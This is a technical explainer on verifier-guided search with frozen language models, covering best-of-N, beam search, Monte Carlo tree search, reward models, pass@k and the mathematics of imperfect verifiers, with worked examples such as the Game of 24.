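# Verifier-guided search over frozen language models: planning without changing the weights

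## Language models, search and verifiers: the terms needed

Verifier-guided search uses a language model to solve problems without retraining it. The model produces many candidate steps or answers, a verifier scores them, and a program continues from the ones that score well. Systems built this way have solved puzzles and planning problems that the same model mostly fails when it writes a single answer. The ability to solve them may already have been in the model, or it may come from the verifier or the program.

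### Predicting the next token

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and puts out a probability for every token that could come next. To get an answer, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and feeds the longer text back in. The probability of a whole answer $r$ to a problem $p$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

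$$P(r \mid p) = \prod_i P(r_i \mid p, r_1, \ldots, r_{i-1})$$

Because the draw is random, one model can give many different answers to the same problem. A setting called temperature controls the spread. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities, so unlikely tokens come up more often. Xiao and Zhu (2025) point out in *Foundations of Large Language Models* that this makes the answers more varied but somewhat worse on average. Search needs this variety because it works by choosing between different answers.

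Training sets a model's weights. A frozen model is one whose weights nobody changes, either to prepare it for the task or during the task. It may have gone through any amount of earlier training, and its output can still vary with its input. For example, if a program adds an error message to the prompt, the output probabilities change but the weights don't. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) from search by how each uses a score. In reinforcement learning, a good score changes the weights and so affects all later problems, whereas in search the score guides work on one problem without changing the model.

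### When an early choice decides the outcome

In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers by ordinary arithmetic, using each once, to reach 24. From 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). A player who opens with 4 + 9 is left with 13, 10 and 13, which cannot make 24. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) examined where the language model GPT-4 went wrong on this game when it wrote out its intermediate equations. In around 60% of its attempts, 24 was already out of reach after the first step, which is about three words long. Plain sampling only adds to the text, so the model could not undo that step, and the rest of the attempt was wasted. Models trained for reasoning often write "that fails, try another way" and start afresh within one long answer, but they learned to do this through training that changed their weights.

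Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, distinguish two problems that critics of language models often treat as one. The first is that small errors accumulate. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is over 86%. This calculation assumes that only one exact response counts as right, which is stricter than most real tasks. A model with this problem may have learned a good plan but fail to carry it out. A wrapper that detects the error, backs up and tries another continuation could then recover the plan.

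The other problem arises in training, and Bachmann and Nagarajan demonstrated it with a small puzzle. Several arms run out from the central node of a star-shaped graph, and one of them ends at the goal. The model receives the list of connections, the central node and the goal, and must write the path from the centre to the goal. Only the first move is hard, because every later node has a single onward connection, and even the first move is easy to find by tracing the path back from the goal. But during standard training the model is given the correct path so far whenever it predicts the next node, so it can fit nearly all of the path by looking up the one connection that leads onward. This shortcut removes the training signal that might have taught it to look ahead, so it never learns the first move. Two different network designs failed in this way on new graphs of the same kind they had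 trained on. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (2025) extends the argument to even simpler tasks, such as writing down two siblings and then their parent, where the natural method is to choose the parent first although it comes last in the text.

Bachmann and Nagarajan conclude that no wrapper can recover a plan from a model that never learned one. That is right, but a system can sometimes solve the puzzle without a plan. Suppose the star has five arms and the model picks among them at random. A program that checks whether the finished path ends at the goal, and samples another path if it does not, will usually find the correct arm within a handful of tries. The checker selects the arm, while the model supplies only the path along each arm it tries.

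### Generator, verifier and search procedure

*When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White and colleagues, 2024) describes systems of this kind as having three components: a generator that proposes partial or complete answers, a discriminator that evaluates them, and a planning method that ranks the proposals and manages the interaction between the other two. The discriminator is more commonly called a "verifier", and "search procedure" is a plainer name for the planning method.

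The generator is the frozen language model, which proposes one step at a time. A step may be an equation, an action in a plan or a line of reasoning. The search procedure is an ordinary computer program that keeps track of the problem and the steps so far, requests further steps, and stops when it has an answer or reaches its compute limit. The simplest procedure, best-of-N, collects N complete answers and returns the one with the highest score. Tree search also scores unfinished answers, so it can drop bad ones before the generator finishes them.

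The scaffold is everything that people wrote around these components: the prompts, the division into steps, the record of the current state, any list of legal moves, and the stopping rules. Designing it can take considerable thought. For the Game of 24, Yao and colleagues, not GPT-4, decided that each step should be one equation, that there should be three steps, that each should come with a list of the numbers still unused, and that the program should keep the five best candidates at each level.

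### Kinds of verifier

A verifier's quality depends on how often it accepts correct candidates and how often it accepts wrong ones. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) uses these two rates to define an imperfect verifier. A sound verifier never accepts a wrong candidate. Examples include an arithmetic evaluator for the Game of 24, a plan checker that confirms that each action is legal and that the last one reaches the goal, and Lean, a program that checks formal mathematical proofs.

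A verifier's soundness is relative to what it checks. In a scheme Xiao and Zhu describe, a model writes a short script for a calculation, and the system counts the step as correct if the script runs and returns a valid output. But a script can run without errors and still compute the wrong quantity. Similarly, a faulty computer program may pass all the tests written for it.

When no program can check an answer, developers often train a model to check it. An outcome reward model scores complete answers and is trained on examples marked right or wrong by their final result. It may well give a high score to an answer that reaches the right result through faulty reasoning. Xiao and Zhu give the example of solving 2x + 4 = 10 by halving the 10 and then subtracting 2 for no reason, which produces the correct value, 3.

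A process reward model scores each step of an answer, and the system combines the step scores, for example by taking the lowest or the average. Training the model requires a label for every step. Human experts can provide these labels, but this is expensive. A language model can produce them more cheaply by finishing the answer many times from a given step, with the label recording how often it reaches the known correct result. These labels estimate how likely that model is to reach the correct result from the step, which is a little different from whether the step is valid.

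In self-evaluation, the generator also serves as the verifier. A second prompt asks it to judge its own proposal, and the system uses either its verdict or the probability it gives to the word "Correct". Yao and colleagues argue that such judgements need only be roughly helpful to guide a search. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, reply that optimism about self-evaluation relies on an idea from the theory of computation, that checking an answer is easier than finding one. They see no reason why that should hold for language models, which they believe work by approximate retrieval.

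In voting, or self-consistency, the program samples many answers from the model and returns the most common final result, without judging any of the answers. This assumes that correct reasoning leads to the same result, while mistakes lead to many different ones. Voting requires answers short enough to match one another, and it fails when the model makes one particular mistake more often than it answers correctly.

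These verifiers differ in where their knowledge comes from. Self-evaluation and voting use the generator's own weights. A trained reward model has separate weights, trained on labels the generator may never have seen, so a system can gain learned knowledge while its generator stays unchanged. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimates that training a verifier to choose among 100 candidate solutions took about 0.05% as much computation as the original training. On one mathematics benchmark, the verifier helped as much as a 26-fold increase in the original training computation would have.

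*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) combines many reward models and language-model judges into one verifier called Weaver. With Llama 3.3 70B as the generator and its weights unchanged, the system averaged 87.7% on a set of reasoning and mathematics tasks, about the level of o3-mini, which OpenAI had trained specially for reasoning. The verifiers included 33 other models, some as large as the generator, so the whole gain should not be attributed to abilities Llama already had.

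### Pass@k and latent capability

The usual way to ask what a generator can produce, leaving aside whether anything would recognise it, is pass@k, also called coverage. It is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gives the standard way to estimate it. Draw n answers to a problem, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and compute

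$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that k answers picked from the n are all wrong. If 2 of 10 answers are correct, pass@5 for that problem is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%. The benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems.

A method that picks one answer from a fixed set of k cannot have a success rate higher than pass@k. Saad-Falcon and colleagues call the difference between pass@k and the actual success rate the generation-verification gap. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), a set of 16 answers contained a correct one for 68.93% of the problems, but the selection method picked a correct one for only 37.99%. The gap grew from 22 percentage points with 8 answers per problem to 31 with 16, because the additional samples included correct answers that the selection method often failed to pick.

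A high pass@k can be good evidence of latent capability, a capability that the fixed weights support but ordinary prompting does not show. This holds when a lucky guess is very unlikely to succeed, as with a long plan or a proof. The evidence is much weaker when there are few possible answers. On a multiple-choice test with four options, for example, blind guessing reaches a pass@16 of 99%.

### Three sources of a gain

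When a search system solves a problem that its generator fails alone, the success can draw on three sources.

The generator must already give the correct steps some probability. Kambhampati and colleagues write that external checkers make their system sound, but that its completeness, meaning whether it finds a solution when one exists, depends on what the language model can propose. According to *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), a loop with a sound verifier requires only a generator "expressive enough to provide guesses" for the domain. Even a program that output every legal plan in random order would meet this requirement, though it would not be planning.

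The verifier also contains knowledge, whether a programmer wrote it as rules or a reward model learned it from labels. People put further knowledge into the scaffold. Kambhampati and colleagues make this last point in criticizing *Tree of Thoughts*, whose developers set up its prompts separately for each kind of problem. They add that where a simulator replaces the verifier, "someone has to write that simulator too".

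A frozen language model can generate different solutions to the same problem, but its weights do not change between attempts. A verifier checks each solution and rejects those that fail. A search procedure sets the order of steps, including when to check a partial solution and when to start again. When the system finds a good solution, the model must already have been able to generate it, the verifier selected it, and the search procedure avoided extending bad partial solutions. To measure what each part contributed, an experimenter could replace the verifier with random selection, remove the search procedure, or count how often the model generates a good solution on its own.

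Shares of credit calculated this way need not add up to 100%. If the sauce requires both the taster and the apprentice, each gets full credit for it. Experiments on search systems have the same problem. They can show what happens when one part changes and the others stay fixed, which is more useful than a percentage for each part.

### Why the bare model can mislead

The division matters to anyone who tests a model before release, because testing the model alone may understate what the same weights can do inside a loop that somebody builds later. Davidson and colleagues surveyed a range of such additions, including search, and found that most raised benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have. They worked from other teams' published results and place little confidence in any single estimate. They had too little data to estimate the gain from *Tree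 of Thoughts*. They advise developers to keep a safety buffer by starting protective measures at a level of measured capability below the one considered dangerous.

A recent result illustrates how much the program around a model can change its score, although it concerns memory, not search. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. It scored 99.9% with a different program that preserved its reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, it still scored 96.7% with that program when its reasoning effort was set to none.

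## How the search methods work, step by step

### Sampling complete answers

The simplest methods let the generator finish every answer before comparing them. Self-consistency takes a vote among N answers without scoring them, so it uses compute only to generate them. Equivalent answers can split the vote. In the Game of 24, for example, (10 − 4) × (13 − 9) and (13 − 9) × (10 − 4) are the same solution, but they count as separate votes unless a program recognises that they are equivalent.

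Best-of-N generates the same amount of text and adds N calls to a verifier. If the verifier is a process reward model, the program must also combine the step scores into one score per answer. Earlier systems took the lowest score or multiplied the scores together. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) got better results by using only the last step's score. Its reward model estimated the chance of a correct result given everything written so far, so the last score already reflected the earlier steps.

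Weighted voting combines self-consistency and best-of-N. It adds up the verifier's scores for all samples that reach the same answer and returns the answer with the highest total. Suppose three of six samples give 18, with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, two give 15, with scores of 0.6 and 0.7, and one gives 12, with a score of 0.9. Self-consistency returns 18 and best-of-N returns 12, but weighted voting returns 15, whose scores add up to 1.3. Weighted voting takes no more compute than best-of-N, and a single sample with a mistakenly high score is less likely to determine the result.

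With all of these methods, the generator finishes every answer, even one whose first line has already ruined it.

### Keeping the best partial answers

Beam search scores answers while they are still incomplete. In Snell and colleagues' version, the program samples N first steps and a process reward model scores them. The program keeps the best N/M and samples M next steps from each, which brings the number of partial answers back to N. With N = 16 and M = 4, it keeps 4 of the 16 steps and continues each in 4 ways. It repeats this until the answers are complete or it has done 40 rounds, and then takes a weighted vote. Every round generates N steps, so beam search produces about as much text as sampling N complete answers, but more of that text continues the partial answers that scored best. For these searches, Snell and colleagues trained the verifier but only prompted the generator.

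The breadth-first search in *Tree of Thoughts* is very similar. The program keeps the b best positions at each level, but it prompts GPT-4 to list possible next steps in one reply, and GPT-4 also scores the positions. A second prompt tells GPT-4 to try a few quick calculations with the remaining numbers and label the position "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The program requests each label several times and converts the replies into a number.

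Take the input 4, 9, 10 and 13, and suppose the program keeps at most two positions per level and drops any that GPT-4 labels "impossible". With plausible labels, the search could go like this:

| Level | Proposed step | Numbers left | Label | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | sure | kept |
| 1 | 4 × 9 = 36 | 10, 13, 36 | maybe | kept |
| 1 | 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | impossible | pruned |
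| 2, from 4, 4, 10 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 4, 6 | sure | kept |
| 2, from 4, 4, 10 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 8, 10 | impossible | pruned |
| 2, from 10, 13, 36 | 36 − 13 = 23 | 10, 23 | impossible | pruned |
| 3, from 4, 6 | 4 × 6 = 24 | 24 | sure | solution |

GPT-4 rates the step 13 − 9 = 4 "sure" because a short trial finds 4 × (10 − 4). The program prunes the opening 4 + 9 = 13, which can't lead to 24, so the generator never extends that branch. The "maybe" for 4 × 9 = 36 is too generous, since 10, 13 and 36 can't make 24 either. That mistake wastes little computation, because with two numbers left there are only a few operations to try, and the branch ends at the next level. It would be worse to reject a good position. If GPT-4 had called 4, 4, 10 "impossible", the program would have permanently dropped the only path to a solution in this tree.

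Yao and colleagues mention that the search could use less computation if it stopped as soon as the program found a solution, or kept fewer than five positions per level when some look impossible. They report that the tree search generated about 5,500 tokens per game and cost $0.74, while 100 separate answers with written-out equations took 6,700 tokens and cost $0.47. At the token prices implied by their other figures, 5,500 tokens should have cost about half of the reported $0.74, so the true count may be closer to 11,000.

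Depth-first search follows the most promising step as far as it can, then backs up to the previous position and tries the next best. Yao and colleagues used it for small crosswords, which take up to ten steps. At each position, GPT-4 proposed words with confidence levels, then used a separate prompt to judge whether every remaining clue could still fit the letters on the board. If it judged any clue impossible, the program backed up. The program stopped after 100 steps and returned the deepest position it had reached. This method can find a solution after generating very little text, but it can also reach its limit while still searching below one bad early choice. It also depends on the judging prompt. GPT-4 misjudged the obsolete word "agend" as a misspelling of "agenda", and an error like that can make the program abandon the correct branch.

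Best-first search keeps every position it has generated and always extends the one with the highest score, wherever it is in the tree. It can therefore return to an early branch that beam search would have thrown away.

### Looking ahead before choosing

A step can look good without leading to a solution. Lookahead search therefore modifies beam search by having the generator continue each candidate step for up to k further steps before the program decides which candidates to keep. The verifier scores the end of each continuation, and the program uses that score to judge the candidate step. Snell and colleagues generated the continuations at temperature 0, so the generator always took the most likely token, to reduce the effect of chance on the comparison.

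The compute for a lookahead search is counted as N × (k + 1) sampled answers, where N is the number of partial answers and k is the number of lookahead steps. A search with 16 partial answers and three lookahead steps counts as 64 ordinary samples, so it must beat best-of-64 to be worthwhile. Beam search is the special case with k = 0.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) builds its tree over many iterations, using earlier results to decide where to search next. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, used it. *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) adapted it to a frozen language model, LLaMA-33B, in a system called RAP. RAP uses one prompt to have the model propose actions and another to have it predict the resulting state. In Blocksworld, a puzzle about restacking blocks, an action might be to pick up the orange block,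 and the state describes where all the blocks are.

Each iteration has four phases:

1. In selection, the program starts at the root and moves down the existing tree, choosing one child at each level, until it reaches a position without children.
2. In expansion, the generator proposes d actions from that position and predicts the state after each. These become d new children.
3. In simulation, the program plays on to an end. At every step it samples d actions and takes the one with the best immediate reward.
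4. In back-propagation, it uses the rewards along the path to update the estimated value of every action on it, and it also updates the visit counts.

RAP's reward can combine the probability the model gives to an action, the share of repeated state predictions that agree, and the probability of "Yes" when a prompt asks whether the step is correct. For Blocksworld, Hao and colleagues used the action's log probability and the number of goal conditions the predicted state met, which the scaffold counted. The scaffold also worked out which actions were legal, so the model didn't have to know the rules to avoid illegal moves.

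The selection phase needs a rule for choosing between a child that has done well and one that the program has barely tried. The usual rule is UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees). At position $s$, it chooses the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + w\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(\text{child})}}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the action's estimated value, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the current position, and $N(\text{child})$ is the number of visits to the position the action leads to. The square-root term gives a larger bonus to children with fewer visits, and $w$ sets its size. An unvisited child would cause a division by zero, so programs either visit such children first or add a small constant to the denominator.

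Suppose $w$ is 1 and the current position has 10 visits. One child has a value of 0.6 after 6 visits, another 0.5 after 3, and another 0.2 after 1. Their scores are about 1.22, 1.38 and 1.72, so the program next explores the child with the lowest value, because one visit gives little evidence about it. If that visit also returns 0.2, the child's score drops to about 1.29, and the program next explores the child with a value of 0.5, whose score is now 1.39. If $w$ were 0.3, the original scores would be 0.79, 0.76 and 0.66, and the program would explore the child with the highest value first.

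A variant called PUCT, known from the game-playing program AlphaZero, replaces the bonus:

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

$P(s,a)$ is a prior, which in a language model system can come from the probability the generator gives to the step, and $N(s,a)$ counts how often the program has taken the action. If the three children have priors of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and $c$ is 1, their scores are about 0.92, 0.66 and 0.36. The program therefore picks the child with the highest prior, even though another child has been explored less. This shortens the search if the generator gives good steps high probabilities. If it gives the correct step a low probability, PUCT takes longer to reach that step.

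When the iterations run out, the program chooses an answer from the tree. It can follow the highest values down from the root, take the most visited leaf, or return the path with the highest reward in any iteration. Hao and colleagues often got the best results with the highest-reward path. For mathematics problems, where only the final result matters, they also combined the answers from different iterations.

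### What the methods cost

A single MCTS iteration can take a lot of compute. If RAP samples four actions at each step and has five steps to go, it generates about 20 steps, as much as four complete five-step answers, not counting the predicted states. Wei and colleagues give 16 to 128 iterations as typical for mathematics, with trees 8 to 20 steps deep.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Get Lost in the Trees*, measured several methods on the same problems. GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems, and MATH of harder competition problems. The figures are average generated tokens per problem:

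| Method | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 80 | 250 |
| Ten answers, with any of the voting or best-of-N methods | 830 | 2,440 |
| Beam search, five beams | 1,550 | 6,500 |
| Best-first search | 2,470 | 6,510 |
| MCTS | 10,700 | 59,000 |

On GSM8K, MCTS generated about 13 times as many tokens as best-of-N and reached 83.8% accuracy, compared with 81.9% for best-of-N. These token counts exclude the verifier's computation, because a verifier that only returns a number generates no text.

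Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling*, found the opposite order. Their MCTS, with 12 iterations, generated fewer tokens than beam search with 8 beams and was slightly more accurate. Their explanation is that MCTS uses results from earlier paths to choose the next one, while beam search extends a fixed number of candidates at every step, regardless of their quality. The two studies also used different settings. Wang and colleagues' MCTS opened eight children at the root and four at later positions, and their beam search had only five beams. MCTS settings vary so widely that knowing a method uses MCTS is little help in predicting how many tokens it will generate.

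Two methods that generate the same amount of text can also take different amounts of time. Beam search can extend all its candidates at once, whereas each MCTS iteration depends on the visit counts and values from the one before. To run several iterations at the same time, Kim and colleagues count unfinished visits as complete. This lowers the exploration bonus of a branch that one process is already exploring, so the other processes tend to explore different branches.

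They also stop hopeless searches early. Their program multiplies the step scores along a path, and since no score exceeds 1, the product can't rise as the path grows. If the threshold for accepting an answer is 0.3 and the steps so far score 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6, the product is already 0.24 and no continuation can reach the threshold. The program can stop once this holds for every open branch. That happened in only about 5% of cases on a set of 500 MATH problems, so they relaxed the rule to ignore branches whose first step had a low score. Either way, stopping early can lose a correct answer if the verifier scores its steps too low.

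### Why text is harder to search than a board game

In chess and the Game of 24, the rules determine which moves are legal. The four numbers in the Game of 24 allow at most 36 first equations, then at most 18 second equations and 6 third ones, for a maximum of 3,888 sequences. An ordinary program can try them all almost instantly, without a language model. The possible next sentences of an argument can't be listed this way, so a search program can choose only among the handful it samples from the model.

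The system's designers also choose the size of a move. According to Wei and colleagues, some systems treat each reasoning step as a position in the tree, while others treat each complete solution as a position and move between them by rewriting. Small steps give the verifier more chances to intervene, but they also create more branches, which take more compute to search.

Many of those branches differ only in wording. Wang and colleagues found that the program explored steps such as "3+4=7" and "4+3=7" as separate branches. When they grouped sampled steps by meaning, the number of steps per group rose steadily as they sampled more. Widening the search therefore added fewer new ideas than branches.

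This also distorts the visit counts in MCTS. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026), by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, gives an example from a real search. The program had visited one derivation by substitution eight times. A reworded version of it and a different approach had one visit each. UCT gave both the same exploration bonus, although the reworded version was hardly new.

Zhang and colleagues calculate the cost of this in a simplified problem with a single choice, repeated $T$ times. Each inferior approach $c$ comes in $m_c$ equivalent wordings and earns $\Delta_c$ less reward on average than the best approach, which has only one wording. Over a long run, the total reward lost is approximately

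$$2\ln T \sum_c \frac{m_c}{\Delta_c} \quad\text{with separate counts, and}\quad 2\ln T \sum_c \frac{1}{\Delta_c} \quad\text{with shared counts.}$$

If every inferior approach has five wordings, counting each wording separately loses five times as much as counting them together. There is also a proof of a similar result for whole trees. But these results are limits for very large $T$, so they may not be very informative about a search with a few dozen iterations.

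Scoring is another difference. The rules of a board game determine what position a move leads to and who has won at the end. To score a half-finished argument, the program relies on an estimate that can change with the wording. Wang and colleagues sampled ten correct solutions per problem and found that the verifier's scores for them could vary widely, especially on hard problems. In best-first search, this variation can make the program keep switching between branches and finish few. Wang and colleagues reduced the effect by averaging the scores of two verifiers and by training the verifier on its estimates at later steps as well as on final results.

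### Remedies for redundant branches

One remedy is to merge positions that mean the same thing. Wang and colleagues' system, FETCH, uses a small separate model to turn each new step into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then groups steps with similar embeddings and treats each group as one position, giving it the score of its best member. An off-the-shelf embedding model often missed differences between numbers, a serious flaw in mathematics, so they trained it further on about 100,000 pairs of steps. Its similarity scores then correlated with human judgements at 0.88 on GSM8K, up from 0.46, but at only 0.66 on MATH.

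Merging reduced the tokens used per GSM8K problem from 2,470 to 880 for best-first search and from 10,700 to 3,030 for MCTS, with slightly higher accuracy in both cases. Merging doesn't change the generator, so it would work with a frozen one. But in these experiments Wang and colleagues had first trained the generator on GSM8K's training problems, so the accuracy figures don't describe a frozen model.

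Another remedy avoids creating unnecessary branches at all. Li (2025), in *Chain-in-Tree*, has a model judge, before each expansion, whether the next step is routine. If it is, the program adds that one step and moves on, and otherwise it branches as usual. Suppose beam search samples $k$ continuations from each position, keeps at most $B$ positions and runs for $D$ levels. The number of calls to the generator is then

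$$\sum_{t=0}^{D-1} k\,\min(B, k^t)$$

With $k$ and $B$ both 5 and four levels, this comes to 80 calls. If the first two steps are routine, they take one call each and branching starts at the third level, for a total of 32. Li proves that this method never needs more generator calls than the original search, but the proof doesn't cover calls to the judge.

Li tested the idea with frozen off-the-shelf models and claims a 75–85% reduction in running time, but several of the detailed results show smaller reductions, including one of about 40%. A weak judge can also reduce accuracy, because it calls too many steps routine and the search then becomes ordinary sampling, which cannot go back to correct an error. When the small model LLaMA3-8B judged its own steps on MATH problems, its beam search accuracy fell from 39% to 27%, below the 34% it reached by writing a single answer.

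Li also tried sampling several next steps and branching only if fewer than half of them agreed. This method doesn't require judging difficulty directly, but it was less reliable. In some settings it used more compute than the full search because a few problems produced unusually deep or wide trees.

A search program can also use the generator's own probabilities to decide where to branch. After each result from an outside tool, Zhang and colleagues' program generates a short stretch of text and measures its entropy, meaning how widely the probability is spread over possible next tokens. It starts a new branch only if the entropy is clearly higher than in the preceding text. Entropy can be measured on a frozen model as long as the program has access to the model's token probabilities.

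Zhang and colleagues replace the visit count $N(\text{child})$ with a learned estimate. Each time a position comes up, their program pairs it with a new random list of +1s and −1s, and a small added network learns to predict the list from the generator's internal activity. The network can match a single list exactly, but after $n$ visits its best prediction is the average of $n$ different lists. The mean square of that average is about $1/n$, so the program can estimate the count from the size of the prediction. Positions with similar internal activity get similar predictions, so a reworded derivation shares the count of the original.

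Zhang and colleagues trained the generators in these experiments on examples and then by reinforcement learning, so the generators were not frozen. In one comparison, they held each trained generator fixed and switched from ordinary to learned counts, which raised average accuracy on five mathematics competitions by 3.79 percentage points for one generator and 2.71 for another. But both had learned with the help of the same counts, so the gain might be smaller for a generator that had not. The counting network also stops learning before the test, so its counts during a search reflect how familiar an approach was in training and don't rise when the program tries that approach again on the current problem. The design doesn't require a trained generator, since the network only reads the generator's activity and its own training doesn't change the generator's weights.

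## What theory says search can and cannot add

### The gain from checking each step

A short calculation explains most of the advantage that tree search can have over sampling complete answers. Suppose a solution takes $H$ steps and the generator gets each step right with probability $p$, whatever came before. A single chain of steps then succeeds with probability $p^H$. If the program samples $K$ complete chains and a perfect verifier checks the final answers, the chance of finding a right one is $1-(1-p^H)^K$. Now suppose the program samples $K$ candidates at every step, and a perfect verifier picks a right one whenever there is one. A step fails only if all $K$ candidates are wrong, so the search succeeds with probability

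$$\left(1-(1-p)^K\right)^H$$

With $p = 0.5$, $H = 8$ and $K = 4$, the results are very different:

| Method | Steps generated | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| One chain | 8 | 0.4% |
| Four complete chains, perfect final check | 32 | 1.6% |
| Four candidates per step, perfect step check | 32 | 59.7% |

To reach 59.7% with complete chains, the program would need about 232 of them, or 1,856 steps. One wrong step makes a complete chain fail, while step-level search keeps the right steps and replaces only the wrong ones. However, step-level search calls the verifier 32 times instead of 4.

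If right steps are so rare that $Kp$ is small, step-level search multiplies the success rate of a single chain by about $K^H$, while sampling complete chains multiplies it by only $K$. Hong, Yu and Pan (2026), in *Amortized Reasoning Tree Search*, call this growth search-based probability amplification. The approximation overstates the gain when right steps are common. In the example, $K^H$ is 65,536, but the actual gain is a factor of 153.

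Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, express the same difference through coverage coefficients, which differ from pass@k. A coverage coefficient measures how much more probable a step or whole answer is among correct answers than in the model's ordinary output. In the example, it is 2 for a single correct step and 256 for a correct chain. When sampling complete answers, the time needed to find a correct one grows with the whole-answer coefficient, which can double with each added step. With exact scores for partial answers, the time grows only with the one-step coefficient times the number of steps.

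### When the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that every step is equally hard. Suppose instead that a coin toss decides whether each step is easy or hard, and that the generator gets an easy step right 90% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time. The average success rate per step is still 50%, and a single chain still succeeds 0.4% of the time. But the four candidates for a hard step often include no correct one, so step-level search now succeeds only 4.2% of the time. The average error rate per step is therefore a poor predictor of how much search will help.

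The step verifier also has to judge unfinished work correctly, which is much harder than checking a finished answer. In the Game of 24, for example, the opening 4 + 9 = 13 is correct arithmetic but a losing move. To reject it, a verifier must work out whether the remaining numbers can still make 24, and a program that does this by trying every combination has itself solved the game.

A perfect step verifier makes the generator much less important. With 40 candidates per step, a generator that gets each step right only 10% of the time would complete eight steps correctly 89% of the time. Such a result should be attributed mostly to the verifier.

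Small verifier errors build up over many steps. Suppose the verifier in the original example approves every right step but also 10% of the wrong ones, and the program continues from the first approved step. The success rate falls from 59.7% to 33%. Even with unlimited candidates per step it can't exceed 47%, and over 20 steps the limit is 15%. A perfect check of the final answer would help a lot, because the program could rerun the search whenever the answer failed. Five runs at 33% each would find a correct answer 87% of the time.

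### Steps the generator does not produce

If one necessary step has probability zero, every formula above gives zero, however good the verifier is. Language models give almost any text some probability, so in practice the problem is usually that a step is too rare to find. Suppose seven of the eight steps each have a 50% chance of being right and the eighth has a 1% chance. With four candidates per step, the search succeeds 2.5% of the time. Finding the rare step takes 100 samples on average, and a step with a probability of one in a billion would take a billion.

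Search can draw more samples for such a step, or change the prompt by adding an error message or a partial result. If the new prompt makes the step more likely, some of the gain comes from the added information.

### Wrong answers that pass the check

Now let $p$ be the chance that a complete answer is right. The verifier accepts right answers at rate $t$ and wrong ones at rate $f$, and the program returns the first answer it accepts. Each sample is right and accepted with probability $pt$, and wrong and accepted with probability $(1-p)f$. The first accepted answer is therefore right with probability

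$$\frac{pt}{pt+(1-p)f}$$

The number of samples does not appear in this formula, so drawing more makes it more likely that the verifier accepts something, but not that the accepted answer is right. The odds that the accepted answer is right are the generator's odds multiplied by $t/f$. If the generator is right 10% of the time and the verifier accepts every right answer and a quarter of the wrong ones, the accepted answer is right only 31% of the time. To raise this to 90%, the verifier would have to accept no more than about 1.2% of wrong answers. With a sound verifier, $f$ is zero and every accepted answer is right.

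Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied this limit on two sets of small programming tasks. They used each benchmark's original tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests to decide whether an accepted program was correct. A larger share of the accepted programs were wrong when the model was weaker. If that share is high enough, unlimited sampling from a weak model cannot match one attempt by a stronger model. Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models understand the tasks less well, but the formula alone would produce some of this pattern, because with the same $t$ and $f$, a lower $p$ means that a smaller share of accepted answers are right.

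The formula applies to one problem at a time, and using it with an average over many problems gives too high a figure. Stroebl and colleagues set out a model with two kinds of task and filled it in with values for Llama 3.1 8B. About 58% of tasks are easy, and the model solves these 87% of the time. It solves the hard ones 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct program and 25% of incorrect ones. With these values, the successive attempts look like this, each row assuming that the tests rejected all earlier attempts:

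| Attempt | Chance that the task is easy | Accepted and right | Accepted and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 56% | 11% |
| 2 | 17% | 26% | 19% |
| 3 | 3% | 15% | 21% |

Later attempts succeed less often because the tasks that still need them are mostly hard, even though the attempts on any one task are independent. By the third attempt, the program is more likely to accept a wrong answer than a right one. With unlimited attempts, it would return right answers to 72% of tasks and wrong answers to 28%. Applying the formula to the average success rate of 56% would have overestimated the share of right answers at 84%.

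Whether the extra attempts are worthwhile depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If the penalty equals the reward for a right answer, the program should stop after two attempts. In tests with real samples, where the penalty was four times the reward, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models. These results apply to accepting or rejecting answers one by one, whereas best-of-N compares scores, which creates a different problem.

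### Why the highest score is often too high

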